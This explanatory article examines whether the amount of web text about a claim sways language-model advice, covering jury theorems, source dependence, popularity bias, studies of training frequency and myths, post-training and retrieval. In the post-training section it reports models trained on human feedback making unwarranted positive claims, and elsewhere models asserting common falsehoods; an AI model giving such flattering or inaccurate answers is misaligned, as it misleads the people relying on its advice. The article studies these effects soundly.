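# Online discussion volume as a hidden proxy for truth in AI model advice

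## What is a proxy for truth, and when is discussion volume a good one?

A proxy for truth is a cue that stands in for accuracy when accuracy itself is hard to check. Diners use the queue outside a restaurant this way, and scholars use citation counts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of web text, and many also search the web before they answer. Both processes expose them to discussion volume, which is the amount of text about a claim, tool or product in the material a model learns from or looks up. Volume is a hidden proxy when it shapes an answer in place of the thing the user asked about and nothing in the answer shows this.

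An office manager might ask a chatbot how often staff should change their passwords. For decades IT departments told people to do it every 60 or 90 days, and many company policies, help pages and magazine tips on the web repeat that advice. Since 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has recommended against scheduled changes, because people who must keep inventing passwords tend to pick weak, predictable ones. It instead advises a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. For at least some years, the web almost certainly had more text recommending the older rule, even though the newer one was better supported. The balance of text may have shifted since.

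If the chatbot answers "every 90 days", discussion volume is one possible explanation. The model may instead have given weight to an official document that was once correct, or interpreted the question as being about complying with an existing company policy. This subject is difficult mostly because we can't tell why a model gave a wrong answer just from the fact that the answer is common.

### How web text reaches an answer

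Web text gets into an answer by two routes. The first is training, in which a developer feeds the model an enormous number of passages. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. This step doesn't check whether the sentence is true. If "every 90 days" follows a phrase about changing passwords in ten thousand passages and another continuation follows it in a hundred, the model's prediction error is lowest when it makes "every 90 days" about a hundred times as probable as the other continuation.

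That picture is simplified, because a model can also learn that technical standards continue the phrase differently from magazine tips. Developers also filter the text, remove many duplicates, and then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. Any of these steps can weaken the link between how often a claim appears in the raw text and what the chatbot tells the office manager. A model's parametric memory is what it can state from training alone, without search.

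The other route is retrieval. Software turns the user's question into a search query, fetches some documents, and places their text in the model's input before the model writes anything. Discussion volume can affect the answer at two points. A heavily discussed claim has more pages competing for places in the search results, and then, say, eight of the ten pages retrieved may repeat that claim. Training can take in thousands of copies of a statement, and its effect lasts until the developer trains the model again. By contrast, retrieval usually brings in a handful of pages, which may have been published that morning, and extra copies of a page matter only if they are among the few retrieved.

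### Volume, stance, popularity and reliability

Suppose 1,000 web pages discuss a herbal sleep remedy. Of these, 300 take a side on whether it works, and 240 of those are in favour. A rival remedy has 50 pages, of which 40 take a side and 38 are in favour. The first remedy leads on discussion volume by twenty to one. It trails by 80% to 95% on balance of stance, which is the share of supporters among the texts that take a side. It also leads on the number of supporting texts, 240 to 38, but that figure mixes volume and balance. All of these numbers could be the same even if careful trials found that neither remedy worked.

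The trials would test reliability, which is how often a source or recommendation turns out to be right when checked against an independent standard. That standard might be a clinical trial for a drug, a set of tests for a piece of code, or a laboratory comparison for a washing machine.

Popularity, the number of people who use, buy or like a thing, differs from all of these, though it often correlates with discussion volume. A compression library may run inside millions of phones whose owners have never heard of it, while a product recall can generate more posts in a week than the product's satisfied buyers write in ten years. Popularity bias means recommending well-known items more often than their merits or their fit to the request justify. The definition needs some standard of merit, because recommending a popular item is not bias if the item is the best one.

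Good things often attract users, and users write about them, so quality and discussion volume tend to rise together. Finding that a chatbot recommends much-discussed tools is therefore very weak evidence that volume itself influences its advice. To test for that influence, a researcher can hold the quality of a claim fixed and change only the amount of text about it. Or the researcher can collect questions on which volume and an independent standard favor different answers, and see which answer the model gives. The second method has the advantage of using real questions, but the much-discussed answer may also differ from its rival in other ways, such as age or the standing of its publishers.

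An experiment on people shows how the controlled design works and how easily it ends up testing something else. In *Social meta-inference and the evidentiary value of consensus*, Ransom, Perfors and Stephens (2021) showed 344 participants a series of neutral posts, each raising a claim such as "golf is a sport". Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, read some replies, and rated it again. Four replies always argued for one side, and none, one or four argued for the other. The researchers separately varied whether the four replies came from one account or four, and whether they repeated one argument in slightly different words or made different arguments.

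The lead in number of posts moved beliefs most, nearly twice as far as the number of distinct people did. Variety of argument made little difference. One person making the same point four times was at least as persuasive as one person making four different points. In the terms defined above, the researchers varied balance rather than volume. The favoured side always had four posts, while the other side had zero, one or four. A test of volume would compare 4–1 with 40–10, which keeps the ratio the same but increases the number of posts tenfold. Studies of language models can also confuse balance with volume.

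### When counting heads is rational

Following the more common opinion is sometimes right, and a theorem specifies when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces it to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. The theorem concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong statistically independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (taking odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

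The majority's accuracy rises quickly as voters are added. If voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, a majority of eleven about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. With more votes, the share that are correct tends to be closer to 60%, so a wrong majority becomes less likely. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

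The condition on competence is weaker when a question has more than two possible answers, as many requests for advice do. The correct answer wins in a large enough crowd as long as each voter is more likely to choose it than to choose any particular wrong one. If 30% of writers have the right answer and the other 70% split evenly across seven mistakes, the right answer wins with 30% against 10% for each mistake. If that 70% all make the same mistake, the right answer loses. A vote count therefore protects against scattered errors far better than against coherent errors, which are falsehoods that people repeat in one consistent form.

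Independence is the harder condition to meet. It fails even among voters who have never spoken to each other, because they share evidence, schooling and habits of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to restore independence, which is to take these shared causes as given. The votes may well be independent then, but some sets of shared causes are misleading, and given those, the typical voter does worse than a coin toss, so the assumption of competence fails.

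Dietrich and Spiekermann later proved a more modest theorem that allows for this. Provided that shared circumstances help voters at least as often as they mislead them, the majority is still right more often in larger groups, but its accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth (plus half the probability that they favour neither side). If the evidence in circulation points the right way on 80% of questions and the wrong way on the rest, an infinite crowd gets 80% of them right. Scheduled password changes, for example, seem sensible to anyone who thinks about thieves but not about how tired employees behave, and ten thousand more people reasoning the same way wouldn't have discovered the problem.

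A jury also gives everyone one vote, but sources on the web vary widely in quality. *Jury Theorems* notes that adding less competent members to a group can make its majority less accurate. The remedy is to weight the votes. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that when voters are independent and their accuracies are known, the best rule weights each vote by the voter's log-odds of being right, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right.

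The same rule is easier to use when belief in a claim is expressed as odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each source that asserts the claim multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the source would assert the claim if it were true divided by the chance that the source would assert it if it were false. A source that is right 60% of the time, on true and false claims alike, multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A source that is right 95% of the time multiplies them by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

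If a claim starts at even odds and the 95% source denies it, the odds become 19 to 1 against it. Each independent 60% source that asserts the claim multiplies the odds in its favor by 1.5. Seven such sources multiply them by about 17, which is not quite enough to offset the denial. Eight multiply them by 25.6, which makes the claim slightly more likely true than false, at about 57%.

Enough weak sources can therefore rightly overrule one strong source. The calculation requires eight, assuming they are independent. An unweighted count would favor the weak sources as soon as there were two, so anyone who counts pages without regard to their quality will misjudge the evidence when there are two to seven weak sources.

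### Copies, shared origins and the effective number of sources

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how a layperson can choose between disagreeing authorities, takes up the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let X be the guru, Y a follower, and H a claim that both of them assert. The likelihood ratio for the pair is a product of two fractions:

[P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false)] × [P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is false)]

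The fraction on the left measures the evidence from the guru's assertion alone, and the one on the right measures what the follower adds. A blind follower asserts H whenever the guru does, whether H is true or false, so both of the follower's probabilities equal 1 and the fraction equals 1, which adds no evidence. A follower who repeats the guru only 80% or 40% of the time also adds nothing, as long as the rate is the same for truths and falsehoods. The follower adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

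A follower who only repeats a guru is exactly as reliable as the guru. Likewise, a mirror of a web page that is right 60% of the time is itself right 60% of the time, so checking the mirror's track record would reveal no problem. But the mirror lacks source independence, which is the degree to which sources reached a claim separately rather than copying it from one another or from a common origin. If a thousand mirrors of that page repeat a claim, the odds that it is true are still 1.5 to 1. Someone who mistook the mirrors for independent sources would multiply the odds by 1.5 a thousand times and get a 177-digit number to 1.

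Repeated opinions can still add evidence, though. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has argued that dependent opinions often carry weight, and Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, works through her objection with the case of a student who copies a neighbour's answer in a logic exam. The copier's agreement adds some evidence if they first checked the answer, and a little even if they only checked that the neighbour was good at logic, because that is new evidence about the neighbour. Barnett keeps the principle that completely dependent opinions add nothing, and counts an opinion as completely dependent if someone who had learned the first opinion could have predicted it with certainty. By this test, a blogger who tries out advice before recommending it counts in part as a new source, but a site that scrapes the blog does not.

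Barnett also describes a case in which nobody copies anyone. One person tells the sex of chickens by watching their heads, while millions of others watch how the birds strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the one person judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because there are in effect only two readings, one from each method. This is common in web advice. Hundreds of reviewers may each run the same benchmark on the same laptop in good faith, and if the benchmark is flawed, they will all be wrong.

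Readers usually don't know the history of sources on the web, so they have to decide how much independence to assume. Goldman reports a suggestion from the philosopher John Pollock that, without evidence to the contrary, we may treat one expert's opinion as irrelevant to whether another holds the same view, and so count opinions. Goldman disagrees because people who work in the same field very commonly take their views from some third person or group. His position looks like the safer default for web text, because copying is easy there and much of it leaves no trace.

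Most real sources fall somewhere between the independent juror and the mirror. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula. If n sources all have the same correlation r with one another, they are worth

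n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent sources. For 100 sources with a correlation of 0.2 this comes to 100/20.8, or about five.

| Correlation between sources | 10 sources are worth | 100 sources are worth | 1,000 sources are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

However many sources there are, if they correlate at r, they carry the weight of at most 1/r independent sources. At a correlation of 0.2, going from 100 sources to 1,000 adds the equivalent of about a fifth of one independent source. By the earlier arithmetic, one source that is right 95% of the time has the weight of about 7.3 independent sources that are right 60% of the time. As a rough comparison, if the weaker sources correlate at much more than 0.14, no number of them outweighs the stronger one.

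These figures are approximations. Clemen and Winkler worked with numerical estimates, such as a sales forecast, and mostly with errors that follow a bell curve. Yes-or-no claims behave somewhat differently, and real correlations aren't all equal. Still, researchers have measured substantial correlations among human experts. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages, with a mean correlation of 0.60, and other studies with correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Those numbers shouldn't be used directly in the table, because they measure agreement between forecasts, which includes agreement that arises because good forecasters are both right, while the harmful redundancy comes from shared errors.

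A single correlation also doesn't show how the sources came to agree. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish sources that share evidence, sources that confer, and sources with a common background. All three can produce the same pattern of agreement, but each requires a different adjustment. Dependence can also be useful. When nobody knows whether a measuring device works, a second matching reading from the same device is evidence that it isn't producing noise, and this is sometimes stronger evidence than a reading from a different device. Pilditch and colleagues also argue that Bayesian networks (diagrams of which variables influence which, with probabilities attached), the standard tool for such calculations, handle a few sources well but fail once the sources belong to even a small social network. They attribute this mainly to limits on what the diagrams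 can represent, and only partly to computing time.

No formula can yet calculate from the web how many independent sources are behind a claim. Methods exist for estimating source accuracy and detecting copying automatically, but they approximate a number that theory has not yet precisely defined for sources that communicate with each other.

### Popularity as a guide to quality

Volume matters for advice about tools and products even apart from whether it indicates truth, because popularity can make a tool better. If a software library has a million users, somebody has already found its common faults, and they have often been fixed. Other people have asked about its error messages and received answers. A programmer who later joins a project that uses the library has probably used it before. Picking the popular library is therefore a sensible bet for a programmer with no other information.

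The argument has limits. Discussing a drug more doesn't make it work better. Even for software, many questions and answers may mean that a tool is confusing, since people have little to write about when a tool simply works. Early popularity can also attract more users, so that the most discussed tool is just the one that became popular first.

Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) simulated that feedback in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*. Their model market has 1,000 items, each with a fixed quality between 0 and 1. Simulated users make 100 million picks, one at a time. With probability β, a user picks by popularity, favouring items near the top of the ranking. Otherwise the user picks by quality, with a probability proportional to each item's quality. Another parameter, α, controls how strongly the popularity-based picks concentrate at the top, and represents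 the effort of looking further down the list.

The average quality of the chosen items is two thirds if nobody follows popularity (β = 0) and one half, no better than picking at random, if everybody does (β = 1). Between those extremes, it depends on α, which sets how far down the list users look. When they look far down, popularity only dilutes the information in the quality-based picks. When they look only at the top few items, whichever items happened to lead early stay on top, which also lowers average quality. Some reliance on popularity helps only in a narrow band around α = 1, where the best share of popularity-led picks is about 0.3. Above that share, users begin to amplify early luck.

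The result supports moderate herding, but it depends on the model defining quality as the chance that a user would choose an item without seeing its popularity. Under that definition, every quality-based pick adds good information to the system. The definition is reasonable for songs but much less so for a claim about drug doses, because most readers who spread the claim can't judge it, and the answer they would choose without seeing its popularity may be the more appealing one rather than the true one.

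Cañamares and Castells (2018), in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, study the question in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or music. They compare ranking items by the number of people who liked them with ranking items by the share of raters who liked them. These two measures are closely analogous to the number of supporting texts and the balance of stance, respectively. Their analysis starts from the fact that a rating exists only if someone discovered the item and then decided to rate it.

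If the chance of a rating depends only on whether the person likes the item, the count and the share both give the best possible non-personalized ranking. If ratings have nothing to do with liking, for example because advertising decides what people come across, the share is still optimal. The count may come close to the best ranking if items differ much more in appeal than in exposure, but it approaches a random ranking if they differ much more in exposure. Usually, discovery depends partly on appeal and partly on other things, and then neither the count nor the share is guaranteed to rank items well.

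They then tested this with about 1,000 music tracks and about 1,000 paid participants. Each participant listened to around 100 randomly chosen tracks and reported whether they liked each one and whether they had heard it before. This gave the researchers an unbiased sample of what people like and a record of what they had found on their own. The researchers built rankings from the tracks people already knew, as an ordinary system would have to, and scored them in two ways. Popularity looked strong when scored the usual way, against likes for tracks that people had already discovered. Against the unbiased sample, its top recommendation did slightly worse than a random pick, and ranking by the share of likes did better than ranking by the count.

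This was a single experiment on music that used liking as the standard, so the below-random result may not apply to other kinds of advice. The gap between the two scores is the more general finding. The usual test overrated popularity because the same exposure had shaped both the test data and the ranking. An evaluation of chatbot advice has the same flaw if its answer key comes from upvotes or sales ranks, and a model that only followed discussion volume could score very well on it.

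## Do models assert what their training text repeats most?

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model is trained only to predict text. As in the earlier password example, its error is lowest when its probabilities for conflicting claims match how often each one appears in the training text, which is called frequency matching.

Suppose the words "staff should change their passwords" appear in 1,000 passages that otherwise look alike. In 800 of them the next words are "every 90 days", and in 200 they are "only after a breach". Let q be the fraction that continue with the 90-day rule, here 0.8, and let p be the probability the model gives to that continuation. (The sum is easier if each continuation counts as a single token.) For each passage, the training procedure charges a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came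 next. The average penalty is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Each passage with the 90-day rule pushes p up, with a force proportional to 1 − p, the amount by which the prediction fell short. Each passage with the other advice pushes p down, with a force proportional to p. The pushes cancel when q(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, which means p = q. At p = 0.8, the average penalty is 0.50, using natural logarithms. The average penalty would be 0.93 for a model that gave the 90-day rule 99%, and 1.33 for one that gave 80% to the newer, better-supported advice.

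Nothing in the formula refers to passwords or evidence, so every term would keep the same value even if researchers found that the 90-day rule had been right.

A chatbot still has to choose words from these probabilities. If it draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, 80% of users get the 90-day rule. If it always takes the most probable words, every user gets that rule, and would even if the text had split 51 to 49.

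Real training is more complicated. A model can learn different frequencies for different kinds of text. It also has too few parameters to store every passage separately, so it has to rely on patterns shared by many passages. If correct statements fit these patterns better than incorrect ones, the model could give them more probability than their frequency alone would. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

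### Early evidence on rare facts and common myths

The best-known early studies used models that are now several generations old. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

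People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so rare questions were probably not harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that those documents caused the earlier success. The document counts were rough, because only about 60% of the matched documents in a sample contained information relevant to the question.

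In theory, models will get some rare facts wrong even when their training text contains no mistakes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves this for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot work out from patterns in the text. After pretraining, a model whose probabilities match its text will invent such facts at a rate close to the fraction that appear in the text exactly once. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining.

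Newer models still show the pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and used an automated system to check the details against scholarly databases. Their formula for the quality of the references is

quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The letters α, β and γ stand for constants fitted to the data. Across 16 models, size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variation in quality. A tenfold increase in the works on a topic added about 0.08 on average. Part of that gain may have little to do with memory, because a topic with millions of papers also offers far more correct references to name than a topic with fifty. A survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026),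 *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, likewise concludes that failures on rarely mentioned knowledge have persisted as models have grown.

In all of these studies, models gave more correct answers about subjects that had more training text. The studies show that discussion volume helps a model recall facts, but they don't test what happens when most of the text is wrong.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models with 817 questions about health, law, superstition and other subjects on which some people hold false beliefs. The questions target imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have high probability under the training text. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3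 defined a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

The researchers had discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the 58% doesn't estimate how often models repeat myths in ordinary use. They also didn't count how often each myth appeared in the training text. Counting "No comment" and true but useless remarks as truthful raised small models' scores. Still, if models assert what their training text repeats most, that would explain why a better predictor of human text repeated more human mistakes.

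That trend has since disappeared. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update to the benchmark, reports that the highest scores now often go to the most capable models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, was probably close to human performance on a version with two answer choices. Scores also seem to improve with size among base models, which have only been pretrained. Larger models may be better at recognising when a question calls for an encyclopaedia-style answer, though the update doesn't test that explanation.

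The scores need some caution. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that never sees the questions and uses only six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked the correct answer 68.9% of the time. Negation was the most useful feature, which makes sense for a test about myths, where the right answer is often that something doesn't happen. A model could therefore score above chance on style alone, though the result doesn't show that the leading models do so.

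### An experiment with right and wrong answers in known proportions

To separate truth from frequency, a researcher has to control how much text supports each answer. Krestnikov (2026) did this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by generating math problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. He used this text to train transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, from scratch. The models had between 3.5 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

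The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, so 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other they were coherent, with one false rule applied to every problem of a type. For example, a(b + c) might always become ab + c.

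Krestnikov's main measure is the share of probability that goes to the correct answer:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

The sum covers every wrong answer the error generator could have produced for the problem, about twelve on average. The right and wrong solutions are equally common, so a model that only matched frequencies would score 50%, however many wrong answers were possible.

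Earlier research mostly used pairwise accuracy, which is how often a model scores the correct answer above one particular wrong answer. That measure overstates the preference for truth when errors are scattered. For example, a model might give the correct answer 50% probability and spread the rest evenly over ten wrong answers, because it can't predict which error the text will contain. Each wrong answer gets 5%, so the correct answer scores higher in every comparison and pairwise accuracy is 100%, even though the model has only matched the frequencies in its training text.

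| Parameters | Correct share, scattered errors (baseline 50%) | Pairwise accuracy, same models | Correct share, coherent error (baseline 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer against scattered errors, 9 points above the baseline. The advantage looked four times as large when measured by pairwise accuracy. At the same model size, the figure was 59.4% with a second corpus, in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution.

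A model that hasn't learned the arithmetic scatters probability over answers that never occurred in its text, so the smaller models' low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. Even when Krestnikov trained the smallest model on a related corpus with no errors, the correct answer got only 64.1%, against 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model.

He also increased the number of random errors per correct solution. With four errors for each correct answer, a model that matched the text's frequencies would give the correct answer a 20% probability, and the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. This figure comes from two training runs, whereas the table averages four. The wrong answers shared the other 63.9%, but each problem had about eight of them, so a typical wrong answer had around 8%. A correct answer can therefore be outnumbered four to one in the text and still be the model's most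 probable answer, provided that the wrong answers differ from each other.

Coherent errors got no such penalty. The correct share was slightly below 50% at every size in the table, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and models assign more probability to shorter strings. Among answers of equal length, it was between 46.7% and 49.3%. Larger models of a newer design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave the correct answer about 55% to 57% against scattered errors and 49% to 51% against a coherent one. Krestnikov found much the same in Wikipedia paragraphs where he had consistently swapped names, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo".

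When a coherent error was more common than the truth in the training text, the model usually scored the error higher. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. Pairwise comparison is fair here because there is only one wrong answer to compare. However, these results come from the smallest model. They also don't show that it exaggerated the majority's share, because a model that gave the false answer a probability of exactly 60% on every problem would score it higher in every pair.

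Mistakes that differed from one another divided the support for wrong answers, as in a split vote, and the model gave the correct answer a modest further advantage. But popular misconceptions are usually consistent. People who recommend scheduled password changes mostly recommend the same thing, so the experiment gives no reason to expect pretraining to filter that advice out. The same would be true of a false claim that somebody planted in identical form on many sites.

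### What Krestnikov withdrew, and what remains open

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. A model that predicts text well can also store it compactly, and one correct rule takes less room than thousands of unrelated mistakes. On this view, the more complicated a system of errors is, the less probability the model should assign to it relative to the truth.

Two experiments seemed to support the idea, but the apparent gains came from probability spreading over more wrong answers. In the first, he increased the number of false rules from one to two, and pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79%. When he counted every possible wrong answer, the change left the correct share at about 48%. In the second, he made a single false rule store more and more constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one false string in the text, but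 fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when he counted every possible wrong answer.

He therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the errors. He also withdrew the claims that coherent errors do better than the truth and that the advantage over scattered errors appears at every model size. Compression is still in the title, but only as a possible interpretation.

Predictability fits the results better. In a further test, Krestnikov let one digit of the problem determine which wrong answer the text would contain, so that the model could learn the connection. The correct share dropped to between 43% and 45% in models of 418 million parameters and above, compared with about 55% to 57% when the choice was random. The correct answer still had a higher probability than the wrong answer that the digit determined. The models may have moved towards the false system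 or only become less confident about the right answer, and the saved data aren't enough to tell which.

Models don't always favor a coherent error over the truth. At every size from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, they favored the truth over a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation and left the rest correct. In another test, the text contained checks that connected the false results to other kinds of problem, and pairwise accuracy rose to between 60% and 71%. Krestnikov didn't compute the share for that test, so some of the rise may come from the flaw in the pairwise measure. But it is plausible that such checks help models favor the truth, and this matters for real training text, where a medical myth may conflict with thousands of statements about how the body works.

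Krestnikov makes no claim about production models, which are far larger and learn from far more varied text. His experiments also stop at pretraining.

### Formality, plausibility and apparent frequency

When two claims have equal amounts of supporting text, other cues can determine which one a model favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of facts, such as different birthplaces and employers. Each set was supported by five short biographies, written in a different style from the five supporting the other set. They continued training LLaMA-2-7B on these biographies and checked which facts it assigned higher probability.

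The models preferred facts in newspaper style to facts in the style of a novel 63.9% of the time, and to facts in social media style 60.7% of the time. They preferred correct spelling to poor spelling 59.5% of the time. With no preference, each figure would be 50%. In a separate family of models, larger models had a stronger preference for newspaper style over social media style.

The researchers could create preferences like these, which look like sensible judgements about source quality, just by adding texts that agreed with one set of sources. They attributed conflicting facts to two groups of made-up newspapers and added neutral texts that mostly agreed with one group. The model then gave more probability to that group's facts about other people, for whom there was no supporting text. The same method erased the preference for newspaper style over novels when the added texts supported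 both equally, and reversed it when they supported the novels nine times out of ten.

So discussion volume can also affect how much a model trusts a source. The best voting rule weights each source by how often it is right. The model in this experiment learned to weight sources by how often they agreed with the majority, which matches the best rule only if the majority is usually right. If large models learn this way from the web, a specialist publication that regularly corrects popular errors could lose influence even on questions that nobody else has written about. This is a conjecture, because the experiment used synthetic biographies and a short period of extra training.

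A statement can also just sound right. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested snapshots of the open model OLMo3 saved during its pretraining. They showed each snapshot a list of obviously true and obviously false statements with the correct labels, followed by a statement whose correct label is surprising. Examples included the true statement that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year and the common misconception that frogs are reptiles. A model that labels statements by plausibility gets these wrong.

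Performance rose and fell between snapshots, while results on standard benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and more general ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which one the model uses. Larger models used the general way more often, but they also went back to the shallow one. The researchers didn't count the text behind each claim, and a claim can sound true without being common. For example, the web may well contain more statements that frogs are amphibians than that they are reptiles.

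van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, looked for a link between truth judgements and frequency in finished chatbots. They began with false claims about climate change that GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA3 and DeepSeek-v2 had each correctly labelled false. They then reworded the claims to express uncertainty, for instance by adding "possibly" or "it is believed that". About 25% of the reworded claims no longer got the label "false". Separately, they asked each model to estimate on a scale of 1 to 100 how often people make statements of that type.

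Claims with higher frequency estimates were less likely to receive the label. Each extra point multiplied the odds of not receiving it by 1.03 to 1.07, depending on the model, so a ten-point difference corresponds to odds about 1.3 to 2 times as high. However, frequency explained little of the overall variation in two of the three models.

The wording of the claims could explain some of the link. Sentences like "Some people believe that the planet is cooling" are common, and this one is literally true even though the planet is warming. Claims reworded in this way did not get the label about half the time. The models also estimated the frequencies themselves, and their estimates may differ greatly from the real counts in their training text. The study is therefore weak evidence that the two judgements are connected.

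### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train a model further on sample answers and feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people or another AI model compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Either way, the objective is no longer to predict web text, so a true answer can become more probable even if it was rare in the pretraining text.

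Post-training reduces the repetition of myths. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that chat models do substantially better on the benchmark than base models with similar scores on tests of general ability. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that feedback from people or AI reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

But human feedback rewards what the raters approve of. If a rater believes in scheduled password changes, feedback will strengthen that advice unless the rater looks it up. Raters may also like good news. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares how often a model made explicitly positive claims before and after training on human feedback. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% where the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% where it was negative. The test did not involve discussion volume, so the result shows a different proxy, approval, replacing frequency.

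An AI grader avoids some human weaknesses but has usually learned from much the same web text as the model it grades. If its judgements lean towards common claims, as van de Sande and colleagues' results hint, it could pass that tendency on to the model. Tests that run code or check a calculation don't have this problem, but few questions about health or household products can be tested that way.

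The way developers score answers also matters. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a model should always guess, even if its best guess has only a 30% chance of being right. When the model has little other evidence, its best guess will often be the version it has seen most.

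Training can reward caution instead. *TruthRL* (2025) tested reinforcement learning aimed at truthfulness on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Of the methods compared, this method gave the highest accuracy and the fewest made-up answers. On questions that almost no method could answer, it produced very few false answers, while the others produced many. Recognizing ignorance is most useful for rare facts. Widespread misconceptions are harder, because a model may give the false answer a high probability, with no sign that it is wrong.

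Feedback also has to cover a misconception to correct it. TruthfulQA notes that developers may design later training to target its questions or similar ones. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has stopped repeating famous myths about mirrors and knuckle-cracking, but weaker evidence that it has stopped repeating an outdated rule in a specialist field that no rater thought to check.

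## How does a model weigh many weak sources against one reliable source?

When an office manager's chatbot searches the web for advice on passwords, it may find nine blog posts that recommend a change every 90 days and one page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that advises against it. The model then has both recommendations in its input, whatever its training text contained. Nine bloggers could rightly outweigh one much more reliable source only if they reached their conclusions independently, so the model needs some idea of how many of the pages are independent.

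### Which passages reach the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers with the help of retrieved documents. The search component typically scores each document's relevance to the question separately, as Ross, van der Vegt, Koopman and colleagues (2026) describe in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. A tenth page therefore isn't scored lower for repeating the first nine. Some systems add a step that lowers a document's score if it resembles those already chosen. This removes obvious copies, but it can also discard a second laboratory's report that independently confirms a result.

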